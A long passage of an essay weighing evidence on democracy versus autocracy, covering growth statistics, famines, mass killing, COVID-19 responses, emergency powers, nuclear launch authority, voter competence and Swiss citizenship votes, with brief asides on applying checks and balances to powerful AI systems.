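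*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021), by Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo, reports that democracy slowed growth between 2001 and 2019. The paper predicts how democratic a country is from old characteristics such as the death rate of European settlers, population density in the 1500s and British legal origin. Settler deaths and colonial law could have affected modern economies in many ways besides elections, so this isn't a clean test of democracy. The result is still a reason not to assume that a benefit estimated mostly from the late twentieth century continues today.

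### Checking growth figures from space

All these studies rely largely on what governments report about their own economies. Governments can more easily make up these figures when they don't face a free press or an independent statistics office. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* recounts that in 1937 the Soviet authorities disliked the results of the census and executed the officials in charge.

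Satellite measurements of night-time light offer a check on reported growth, because places generally become brighter as their economies grow and the light of a whole country is hard to fake. Martinez (2022) compared the two measures in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* He found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimates from this difference that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

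If an autocracy reports annual growth of 5 per cent, its true growth on this estimate is about 3.7 per cent. After 20 years at these rates, its official income would be 2.65 times the starting level, while its actual income would have about doubled.

Martinez finds that differences in economic structure, urbanisation and electrification don't account for the gap. They could have mattered, because an economy that shifts from factories to offices, or that already has electricity everywhere, may produce more without getting much brighter. The gap also follows a pattern that looks like deliberate exaggeration and that a country's climate or taste for street lighting wouldn't produce. In a draft of the study, Martinez found that the gap was larger when growth was low and before elections. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, he explains that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders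 can verify, such as international trade, and concentrate on public investment and government consumption, which nobody else records.

Dictatorships' false growth figures make democracy look worse for growth than it is. When a dictatorship becomes a democracy and starts publishing honest figures, its real growth is compared with the exaggerated growth that the remaining dictatorships report. Correcting for this should raise estimates of democracy's effect on growth, including the low ones, but the 35 per cent exaggeration is an average, so it would be wrong to apply it mechanically to any one country.

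This evidence suggests that moving to democracy eventually raises income by about 5 to 20 per cent, probably nearer the lower end. A gain of 10 per cent over 25 years adds less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. The evidence for a positive effect is moderately good but doesn't rule out zero. It gives little support to the common belief that poor countries need a dictator to get rich. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for harm from democracy at low incomes and found none, although the benefit was larger where more people had been to secondary school.

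### China, Singapore and the luck of the draw

Defenders of autocracy rightly cite China and Singapore. Singapore was poor when it became independent in 1965 and is now one of the richest countries in the world under a party that has never lost power. China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty without free national elections. Even after exaggerated growth figures are corrected, few democracies have grown as fast for as long.

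But people choose these examples because they know how they turned out. Also in 1965, Mobutu Sese Seko seized power in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He ruled for more than thirty years and left the country poorer than he found it. A citizen who welcomed a strong leader that year could not reliably tell whether he would turn out like Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew or like Mobutu. In China, the same party ruled during the boom and during the nearly three decades under Mao Zedong that came before it, so one-party rule alone can't explain the difference between the two periods.

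The economist Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak found in 2005 that growth varies more under autocracy. This alone would put autocracies at the top of a ranking by growth rate. In an invented example, autocracies' long-run growth rates average 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and democracies' average 2.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, five or six autocracies in a hundred will grow faster than 6 per cent a year, compared with fewer than one democracy in a hundred. Almost all the countries growing that fast will be autocracies, even though the average democracy grows faster. The economies of another five or six autocracies in a hundred will shrink by more than 2 per cent a year, but hardly any democracies' will.

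Survivorship bias can also make autocracy look better than it is. Dictators are more likely to fall after a slump, so the autocracies that remain, such as China and Singapore, are disproportionately ones that have done well. South Korea and Portugal are useful comparisons because they stopped being autocracies. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, both grew quickly after democratising, relative to countries that had seemed equally likely to democratise.

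In 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether individual rulers cause these differences. Recessions can drive rulers from power, so they studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. If leaders don't affect growth, it should change no more after these deaths than at other times.

Growth changed more than that when the leader was an autocrat, and the effects were strongest where rulers faced the fewest constraints. Jones and Olken found little sign of any effect in democracies. They estimate that replacing a ruler with one who is a standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. That is several times the average benefit of democracy calculated above, but a change of ruler can also lower growth.

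William Easterly and Steven Pennings argue in *Leader Value Added* (2020) that a country's growth record is a poor way to identify a brilliant autocrat. They adapted methods that education researchers use to separate a teacher's skill from the luck of getting a good class, and found that average growth during a leader's time in office is mostly uninformative about the leader's own contribution.

Autocracies have more volatile growth, so an impressive record there deserves less credit. Suppose leaders' true effects on growth have a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck moves growth by a standard deviation of 5 points in any year. Over ten years some of the luck cancels out, but it still adds a variance of 25/10, or 2.5, to average growth, compared with 1 from the leader. If growth under a leader averages 4 points above normal over those ten years, the best estimate of his contribution is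 4 × 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 1.1 points. In a steadier country, where luck moves growth by a standard deviation of only 2 points a year, the estimate for the same record would be about 2.9 points.

Autocrats can therefore matter a great deal, but nobody can reliably tell which ones are good. A decade of good results is thus a weak reason to give a ruler unchecked power.

### Who lives longer

Higher incomes help people live longer, but health can also improve without economic growth. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2019) covered 170 countries. It measured each country's "democratic experience", a running total of how democratic it had been and for how long, rather than simply labelling it a democracy or an autocracy. Bollyky told MPR News (*Good news about democracy*, 2019) that a longer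 period of democracy gives its benefits time to become institutionalised.

Stanford FSI's *The common denominator to improving health in developing countries* reports that rising democratic experience reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease, other noncommunicable diseases and tuberculosis by 8 to 10 per cent over 20 years. *Democracy improves health outcomes*, in the Australian nursing journal ANMJ, reports that life expectancy was on average 3 per cent higher ten years after a transition to democracy, which would be 18 months for adults who could otherwise expect to live another 50 years. It also reports that democracy accounted for about a quarter of the fall in deaths from cardiovascular disease and transport injuries.

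Bollyky and colleagues find the clearest association between democracy and health for conditions that need a health system with clinics, staff and a steady supply of drugs for years, as high blood pressure does. Foreign donors have paid for much of the fight against HIV and malaria, so a negligent government can partly rely on them, but they have done much less about heart disease and road deaths. If democracies happened to be in luckier places, it would be harder to explain why their advantage is greatest where governments have to do the work themselves.

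The study is still observational. A country's running total of democracy rises slowly, and so do urbanisation, schooling and knowledge of medicine, any of which could improve health too. The researchers adjusted for income and urban development, but they couldn't adjust for everything. In 2006, the political scientist Michael Ross argued that earlier studies of child mortality had left out some well-performing autocracies because those countries didn't publish enough data. Once he included them, he found that democracy did little for the survival of poor people's children.

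An earlier draft of *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2014) did find lower child mortality after democratisation, using four methods. Together, the results make a health benefit likely, though the evidence is stronger for adults with chronic diseases than for the poorest children.

### What elections change

Public spending has the most direct support among the possible explanations for democracy's advantage. Democracies spent more on health whatever their income, according to ANMJ, and the diseases that declined respond to such spending. The 2014 draft also found broadly consistent increases in tax revenue and primary school enrolment after democratisation. Its only other results as strong as these were for child mortality and for economic reforms, such as opening markets to competition. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News' *Study* that many such reforms "get rid of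 special favors" that autocrats had granted their cronies. The findings on investment, secondary schooling and social unrest depended more on the method.

This fits a simple account of elections. A ruler who depends on a few generals can keep them happy with import licences and villas, but one who needs millions of votes can't buy each one, so clinics and schools are a cheaper way to win support. Bollyky and colleagues think free and fair elections probably improved health by making governments more accountable.

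The effect of being able to remove bad leaders is harder to separate from the effect of other restraints on them. Jones and Olken's results suggest that democracies are less exposed to any one person's incompetence, but a study of deaths in office can't show whether the next election or the parliament limits the damage. A prime minister who can't raise taxes without parliament is less dangerous even if she stays in office for twenty years. Elections also remove good leaders, so their benefit probably comes more from avoiding long periods of very bad government than from voters' skill at finding the best candidate.

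The evidence for the information explanation is mostly indirect. Martinez shows that autocracies publish less accurate figures, and a minister who believes false figures will presumably make worse decisions. But he doesn't measure how much the false figures reduce income or how many deaths they cause. Growth is a slow and noisy measure of this harm, which is easier to see in a famine or an epidemic, when people die while officials hide the numbers.

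## Democracies and autocracies compared: disasters and emergencies

A country can have respectable average growth and still starve millions of its people once in a generation. In high-stakes decisions, the worst outcomes matter more than the average, so this section compares how democracies and autocracies handle famines, massacres, wars and epidemics.

### Famine and the free press

The best-known claim about democracy and disaster comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that he could find no substantial famine that had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. His main example is India, which had famines until the end of British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed about three million people. Sen argues that famines disappeared once India had elections and opposition parties.

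Sen gives two reasons why democracies prevent famines. Reporters tell the national government about failed harvests that local officials might prefer to hide, and elections give leaders, who don't go hungry themselves, a reason to act on the news. Prevention is also fairly cheap. People often starve because they have lost the income to buy food, so a government can save them by paying wages for public works such as roads and wells. India did this in Maharashtra in 1973, when food output fell further than it had in most African famines.

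Not everyone agrees that the programme prevented a famine. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), by the famine researcher Alex de Waal, counts both Maharashtra and the earlier Bihar crisis of 1966–67 as famines. Myhrvold-Hanssen's *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) also uses Bihar as evidence against Sen, and draws on doubts that Sen's co-author Jean Drèze raised about the official success story. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer think electoral incentives explain the government's inaction in Bihar, because the people affected were relatively few and had little political influence, while relief would have cost everyone else money.

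Malawi is a different kind of counterexample. According to Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, people starved there despite a free press, competing political institutions and a government that paid close attention to food. Rubin blames worsening relations with the foreign donors that the weak state depended on.

These cases refute the claim that democracy makes famine impossible, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that it makes large famines less likely. De Waal compared famines with freedom of expression scores and found that most large famines happened under heavy censorship. In the countries scholars usually debate, famines at scores above the midpoint killed fewer than 100,000 people, except in southern Sudan in 1988. But censored countries are also more likely to be poor or at war, so we can't tell from this pattern how many deaths censorship causes.

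Sen's defenders would also make his claim impossible to test if they stopped calling a country a democracy as soon as its people starved. The Crooked Timber blog post *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argues that Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe was a democracy in the sense that matters for the theory, because its harassed newspapers would still have reported a famine and Mugabe couldn't rule indefinitely against the people's wishes.

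A country's elections do little for people who can't vote in them. Britain had an elected parliament while Bengal starved, but Bengalis couldn't vote its government out. Sen (1998), in *Insurance Against Famine*, accordingly lists colonies among the places where famines occur. De Waal attributes several recent famines in relatively free countries to attacks on a minority, and he includes Gaza, whose residents have no vote in Israel. (Israel denies deliberately starving them.)

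Sen also concedes that democratic India tolerated chronic hunger. Using figures from the early 1980s, he calculated that India would have had 3.3 million fewer deaths a year with China's death rate, so ordinary deprivation in India killed as many extra people every nine years as China's great famine had. A famine is sudden enough to make headlines and embarrass a minister, but a child's death from poor nutrition in a normal year usually goes unreported. By the same logic, voters would probably react faster to an AI system that shut down a power grid than to one that wrongly refused a few thousand benefit claims every year.

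### How China starved its best farmland

China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history. Sen argues that the policies behind it went uncorrected for three years because there was no opposition party or free press to criticise them. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) explains how those policies turned a poor harvest into mass death.

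China's food production per head fell by about 15 per cent in 1959. Even after the government took its share, the countryside had enough grain for about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 that Meng and colleagues estimate people needed to stay alive. A shortage of that size shouldn't have killed millions unless some places had far less food than others. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per head.

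The cause was the way the government collected grain. It tried to take everything a region produced beyond its own needs, so it took a larger share from fertile regions. It set the quotas in advance, using harvest figures that were often two years old, and didn't adjust them when a harvest failed. Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. The government expects one year in five to be bad and sets quotas that would give each place the same amount of food on average.

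| Tons of food (rounded) | Fertile region | Poorer region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed transfer | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest totals 336 tons, enough for all three places. But the fertile region has lost 50 tons and still has to hand over 106, so it is the only one that runs short.

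Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths, so other causes, such as the political zeal of provincial leaders, may also have contributed. One rationale for the rigid quotas was that they gave local officials less reason to lie about harvests, which officials sometimes understated to keep grain and sometimes exaggerated to win promotion. Beijing couldn't easily check their reports, partly because a purge in 1957 had removed many of its statisticians. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine in July 1959, the leadership didn't believe him, and Mao later dismissed him.

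A more intelligent planner working from the same old figures would have made the same mistake. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give power to a wise individual or a very capable AI. People who know that a policy is failing must also be able to report it safely, and those in charge must have a reason to listen. A free press and elections are one way to do this, and private grain markets are another. India had those markets as well as elections. More than 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths happened in economies without markets, so central planning may deserve some of the blame that Sen puts on dictatorship.

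### Mass killing and war

Governments also kill people on purpose. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that states and other groups murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, and he thought unchecked power explained this better than poverty or ethnic division. Barbara Harff, a leading scholar of genocide, objected that he almost always chose death counts close to the highest guesses. Her objection is a good reason to distrust his total, but it doesn't by itself overturn the comparison between regimes.

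Later research supports a more limited conclusion. Using data from 1820 to 1998, Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006) found in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* that massacres were less likely at very high levels of democracy. They didn't find that the risk declined steadily as countries became more democratic, so a dictatorship that starts holding flawed elections won't necessarily become safer. But in the twentieth century, improvements in democracy were associated with less cruel massacres.

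*Rulers as Mass Murderers* found that rulers were less likely to target civilians when other institutions could block their decisions. Mass killing was no less common where more people took part in politics or where the top office was open to more candidates. This evidence suggests that electing the person who controls a dangerous AI system would protect people less than giving a legislature or a court the power to stop that person.

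Democracies have a less favorable record in war, although established democracies have hardly ever fought each other. The political scientist Jack Levy wrote in 1988 that this pattern was about as close to a law as the study of international relations had come. Voters may be part of the reason. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, British and American respondents were less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if it was a democracy.

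Critics reply that wars are rare and that, for most of history, democracies were too, so the lack of wars between democracies could be luck. If one pair of countries in twenty consists of two democracies, and wars break out between pairs at random, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of the first 30 wars is between democracies. After 200 wars, the chance is less than one in 10,000, so a long enough record would rule out luck. But Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found no clear sign of a democratic peace before 1914, and argued that democracies kept the peace after 1945 because they had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. The finding also depends on how democracy is defined, since India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil in 1999.

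Democracies fight autocracies fairly often, but they seem to choose those wars more carefully than autocracies do. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won more than nine in ten of the wars they started between 1816 and 1987, compared with about six in ten for dictatorships. A prime minister who expects voters to remove her after a defeat has a strong reason to avoid a war she might lose. Alexander Downes has since argued that the result depends on how researchers classify draws and countries that joined a war late. The American war in Vietnam is also an obvious case of poor judgement by an elected government.

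Caution about losing doesn't protect the other side's civilians. *Restraint or Propellant?* finds that in the interstate wars of 1900 to 2003, democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. It also finds that they killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars. A leader whose voters want their soldiers home quickly may prefer to bomb a foreign city, where nobody can vote her out. This history supports the argument that AI weapons need more than a vote at home.

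### COVID-19 and the changing league table

In early 2020, China's response to COVID-19 seemed to show that autocracies cope better with emergencies. China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January and built a hospital there in about ten days. A World Health Organization mission praised its response, while Italy and then New York struggled to find enough hospital beds. By the summer, people in Wuhan were going to pool parties, while the United States had counted more than 100,000 deaths from the disease.

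The speed of the lockdown partly made up for time lost to censorship. Police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, on 3 January for warning his colleagues about the disease. The authorities didn't confirm until 20 January that it was spreading between people.

Early comparisons also relied on the death counts that governments reported. Excess mortality is a better measure because it compares all deaths with the number expected from earlier years, and so includes people who died without being tested. If a country normally has 100,000 deaths a year and has 120,000 in a pandemic year, its excess is 20,000, even if officials attribute only 2,000 to the virus. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the world had 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the reported toll.

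Some of the largest gaps between excess deaths and reported COVID deaths were in autocracies. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak estimated in 2021 that excess deaths were about 14 times the reported figure in Belarus and about 50 times in Nicaragua. But the World Health Organization's estimate for India was also about ten times the official figure, and the Indian government rejected it. India had elections and newspapers but still didn't have an accurate official count, though Indian reporters helped expose the gap by counting funerals and checking death registers.

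Excess mortality doesn't produce a simple ranking of regimes either. Among democracies, New Zealand had roughly as many deaths in the first three years of the pandemic as it would have expected without one, while Peru and the United States did very badly. Trust may explain more of the difference. In a 2022 study of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and other researchers found no clear link between democracy and infection rates, but fewer infections where people trusted their government and, especially, each other. They estimated that raising every country's trust in other people to the level of the top quarter would have been associated with 40 per cent fewer infections, compared with 13 per cent fewer for the same change in trust in government. People who trust their neighbours may be more willing to isolate or get vaccinated to protect them, although trusting countries differ from others in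 many ways.

China then stayed with its strategy for too long. New Zealand also closed its borders, but it reopened after vaccinating most of its people. China was still locking down whole cities in 2022, when only about 40 per cent of its over-80s had received a booster. Protests spread in November, and the government abandoned most restrictions within two weeks, at the start of winter. It initially reported about 60,000 hospital deaths. Hong Xiao and colleagues used university obituaries and internet search data to estimate about 1.9 million excess deaths in two months among people over 30, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

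Even 1.9 million deaths would put China's toll at about 130 per 100,000 people, well below the American toll of more than 300. China's controls probably saved a great many lives before vaccines arrived, so its response was not a complete failure. But it had a year to vaccinate its oldest citizens and plan an exit, and nobody could campaign publicly against the policy without risking arrest, which some people eventually did. Autocratic speed helped much less when the government needed to change its policy than when the right decision was obvious.

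### Emergency powers

Democracies don't have to hold a vote before responding to a disaster. Constitutional emergency provisions typically let the executive act without the usual approval and temporarily restrict some rights. According to the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt in *State of Emergency*, nine in ten constitutions have such provisions, and half of the governments that had them used them during the pandemic. Others relied on ordinary laws. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy points out that Ireland can declare a constitutional emergency only for war or armed rebellion.

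*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes emergency provisions as legal limits on what a government may do, meant to restore normal constitutional order. British ministers, for example, can make emergency regulations on their own, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days in any case. Parliament has decided in advance who may act and for how long, and it can judge the results while the minister is still accountable to it.

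Governments don't always obey constitutional limits on emergency powers. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) identified 115 unlawful declarations among 853 (about 13 per cent), and autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions. Declarations were also more often unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. A government in a hurry may ignore a safeguard it considers too slow, so requiring another approval doesn't always add protection.

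Bjørnskov and Voigt studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After accounting for the number of people each disaster affected, they found more deaths where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concentrated power saved lives in a crisis. They scored constitutions on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on what it could then do, such as dissolve parliament, seize property or censor the press. The power to suspend basic rights had the strongest association with deaths, while the ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference overall.

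The researchers suspect that governments use disasters for other purposes. Rafael Trujillo, for instance, used a hurricane soon after he took power in the Dominican Republic to impose martial law and special taxes, and he ruled for thirty years. But the association between emergency powers and deaths was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. Unused powers can't have caused deaths directly, so badly governed countries may just be more likely to write such powers into their constitutions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that suspending rights doesn't save lives than that it causes deaths.

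India shows that a democracy can abuse emergency powers and recover. Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in 1975, jailed opponents, censored newspapers and sterilised millions of people, many by force. Voters removed her in 1977, but only because she chose to hold an election that a more determined ruler might have cancelled.

### One person and the nuclear button

The United States delegates its most dangerous decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, to the president alone. The order needs no vote in Congress, and the defence secretary cannot veto it. Officers may refuse an order that is plainly illegal, but they are trained to carry out authenticated orders quickly.

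Presidential control of American nuclear weapons began as a limit on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission, and later policy kept the decision with the president so that generals couldn't make it themselves. Speed became a second reason once the Soviet Union had missiles that could reach the United States. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Once warning systems have detected an attack and officers have briefed the president, he or she may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed.

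Defenders of sole authority over nuclear weapons say that an enemy is less likely to attack if it knows that one person can order retaliation at once. But a short deadline leaves little time to catch an error. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no missiles. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a president could wait for confirmation and still retaliate.

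The argument from speed is even weaker when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons. A president considering this step after weeks of losing a war would usually have time to consult others. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring a declaration of war from Congress that expressly authorises a first strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have suggested a lighter check, in which the defence secretary would confirm that the order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal. Opponents worry that such rules would make American threats less credible to enemies and allies.

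The power to launch nuclear weapons belongs to the US presidency and passes at noon on inauguration day to whoever won the election, with no test of judgement, so it doesn't support rule by the wisest. Americans accept that one person must sometimes decide quickly, and they choose that person and can remove them. An expert or an AI system that claimed the same power because it decides better would be making a different argument. But the usual remedy of reviewing the decision and replacing the decision-maker would help very little after a nuclear war, so the checks on a first strike need to come before the order.

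An AI developer could apply this distinction to its own emergencies. A public body could authorise an automatic monitor to cut a malfunctioning model's internet access within seconds and report to it the next morning, since an engineer can restore the connection if the alarm was false. The body should be much more reluctant to let the monitor shut down a model that runs hospital equipment, and it has no comparable reason to let any system start an attack on its own.

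## When majorities get it wrong

Elections let people remove leaders who govern badly, but they also let people who know very little about politics help decide what happens to everyone else. Defenders of epistocracy think this is unjust, and they have better evidence for their view than supporters of democracy often admit.

### Hobbits, hooligans and economists

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. Suppose a jury convicts a man of murder without listening to the evidence, or because its members dislike his religion. Most people would say he deserves a new trial, even if he is guilty. Brennan argues that careless or prejudiced voters wrong their fellow citizens in the same way, because everyone has to live with the government that voters choose.

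Brennan sorts citizens into three types. Hobbits know little about politics and don't much care. Hooligans follow it like football fans, with firm opinions, and tend to ignore evidence against them. Vulcans reason calmly from the evidence. He thinks nearly everyone is a hobbit, a hooligan or something in between. One reason is that a single vote almost never changes a national result, so a voter who spends an evening studying trade policy gets very little for the effort.

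Ignorance might still be harmless if voters' errors cancelled out. Suppose 10,000 people in an electorate of one million know which of two policies is better, and the other 990,000 toss a coin. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, so the informed 1 per cent nearly always decide the result. But if 49 per cent of the uninformed choose the better policy, it gets about 495,100 votes and loses.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks voters make systematic mistakes about economics. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) draws on a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists the same questions. The public was much more likely to blame the country's economic problems on foreign aid, immigration and companies sending jobs abroad. In Caplan's view, people underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, care too much about saving jobs, and think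 the economy is doing worse than it is. Economists tend to be richer and more secure, which might bias them instead, but he found that income, job security and ideology explained only a small part of the gap.

On such questions the average voter would be right less than half the time, and under the jury theorem, adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. But the survey shows only that the public disagreed with economists, who may have been wrong themselves. The public was plainly mistaken about foreign aid, which was about 1 per cent of federal spending. Trade is less clear, because David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson later found that Chinese imports had caused lasting job losses in the parts of America most exposed to them, so people there had good reason to worry.

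### Who sets the exam?

Brennan discusses several ways to give knowledge more influence. A government could require voters to pass an exam, or give extra votes to those who do. The most sophisticated method lets everyone vote but also asks them factual questions and records demographics such as age, income and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had known the answers.

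The statistical step matters, for example, in a hypothetical electorate that is half rural and half urban, where fewer rural voters pass the test.

| | Rural half | Urban half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Support the policy, among those who pass | 40% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Support the policy, among those who fail | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Support the policy overall | 32% | 66% | 49% |

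The policy loses an ordinary vote, with 51 per cent against. If only people who pass the test can vote, it wins with 62.5 per cent, partly because three quarters of those voters are urban. The statistical method weights each half of the population by its true size and estimates informed support at 55 per cent, so the policy still passes despite the majority against it.

American history gives good reason to worry about who would write the questions on a voter competence test. Southern states used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting, and local officials decided who passed. Brennan replies that ordinary people could define competence themselves, since people often know what makes a good doctor or spouse even if they choose badly. That is a reasonable way to settle the definition, but officials would still have to turn it into questions and a pass mark, and a government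 that expected to lose the next election would have a strong reason to interfere.

Requiring voters to pass a factual exam could make the electorate better informed but more partisan. It would exclude many of the citizens Jason Brennan calls "hobbits", who know and care little about politics. But his "hooligans", who are strongly partisan, often know a great deal about politics and would pass. There is little historical evidence on how such a system would work. Britain gave many university graduates a second vote until 1948, but these votes elected only a dozen of more than 600 members of parliament, too few to show whether the country was better governed.

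### The sharks of 1916

Voters don't need to understand economics if they can judge results. They can keep a government when life improves and replace it when life gets worse, which political scientists call retrospective voting. This works only if voters can tell bad government from bad luck. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), Achen and Bartels defend their most famous evidence that voters often can't.

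In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Holidaymakers stayed away, and some resorts had three quarters of their rooms empty in high season. *Did Deadly Shark Attacks Influence The 1916 Presidential Election?* (Spalding, 2026) quotes Achen and Bartels, who wrote in 2002 that "No government has any influence over sharks." But in November 1916, President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the four counties of the Jersey Shore was about 3 percentage points lower than Achen and Bartels would have expected from his 1912 results and the rest of the state.

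Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, the president's party lost half a point in the county of the attack, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They also repeated Achen and Bartels's 1916 comparison of coastal and inland New Jersey counties nearly 600 times, using coastal states and elections without any attacks. In 32 per cent of these tests, the difference was at least as large as in 1916. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* therefore puts the probability of such a result without any shark effect at about 0.32, whereas Achen and Bartels had reported about 0.01.

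Achen and Bartels reply that they never expected shark attacks to affect elections in general. Unlike typical attacks, those in 1916 ruined businesses, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. They add that everyone already knew coastal and inland counties differ politically. They are right about the other attacks, but the comparison with elections without shark attacks still weakens their case. If coastal counties often swing this much anyway, a single election can't show that sharks caused the swing. Their study of droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century is better evidence, because it covers many elections and events that hurt many people. They found that voters usually punished the government for bad weather.

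Even if governments do lose votes after events they can't control, that wouldn't prove that voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) points out that such events can reveal how good a government is. Suppose half of all mayors are incompetent but nobody can tell in calm weather, so voters re-elect them all. After a flood, voters see which mayors had working pumps and remove the rest. Half the mayors would lose their jobs after floods, even though nobody blamed them for the rain.

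A laboratory experiment avoids this ambiguity. In 2012, Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz had participants decide whether to keep or replace an "incumbent" who determined their payments. Participants gave too much weight to recent results and to luck, even though they had the information to judge well and could earn more by doing so. Voters probably confuse luck with skill sometimes. That makes elections less reliable for choosing good leaders, but people who admire successful autocrats make the same mistake and have no election in which to correct it.

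### A vote on your neighbour's passport

Popular votes look worse when they decide one person's fate. Until the early 2000s, most Swiss municipalities let citizens vote on each immigrant who applied to become Swiss. Voters usually raised their hands at a local assembly, but some municipalities used secret ballots and sent voters a leaflet describing each applicant.

In a 2008 poll, 88 per cent of Swiss voters said that country of origin should play no part in citizenship decisions, according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013). But Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* found that in actual votes, country of origin mattered more than language skills, integration or economic credentials. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40 per cent more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

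This doesn't show that politicians would have been fairer. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), by the same researchers, tests that using a change that courts forced on the municipalities. In July 2003, the Swiss Federal Court banned secret ballots on citizenship. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give reasons, and voters in a secret ballot don't give any. A ruling in 2004 raised similar doubts about the assemblies. About 600 municipalities then had to transfer the decision to elected councils.

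The timing makes this close to an experiment. The municipalities didn't choose when to switch, and applications took three to five years, so immigrants couldn't have waited for a friendlier system. Neighbours voted on the cases that came up just before the change, and the council decided those of similar applicants in the same town a few months later.

Under popular votes, about 2 in every 100 eligible foreigners became citizens each year. Switching to councils added 1.2 to that figure, an increase of about 60 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 79 per cent). These figures are shares of eligible foreigners, not of applicants, so they don't measure the approval rate directly. But a rush of new applicants can't explain the immediate jump, because the waiting time is long. A national trend doesn't explain it either, because there was no similar rise among spouses of Swiss citizens,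 whose applications the federal government decided.

The councillors probably weren't much more tolerant than the people who elected them. The anti-immigration Swiss People's Party's share of council seats was about the same as its share of the local vote. But unlike voters, councillors had to justify a rejection in public, and a judge might review it. Swiss law let them reject an applicant for poor language skills but not for being Turkish.

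Hainmueller and Hangartner found several signs that this was the reason. Turkish and Yugoslav applicants gained most from the change. The effect was large where the People's Party was strong and close to zero where it was weak. Councils approved more people after a year with many successful appeals, but appeals made no difference where citizens still voted. Unsuccessful appeals did not have the same effect on councils, which suggests that councillors were not merely trying to avoid paperwork.

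Many voters had therefore been getting these cases wrong by their own standards. They also seem to have accepted the correction, since nearly 64 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a People's Party proposal in June 2008 to let municipalities bring back the ballots.

This supports letting the public set the general rule and leaving individual cases to a body that must explain its decisions. But general rules can be unfair too. In 2009, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters approved a ban on new minarets. Hainmueller and Hangartner expect people to vote more harshly on whole groups than on individuals, because people tend to judge a person they have read about more kindly than that person's group.

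### Should a car spare the young?

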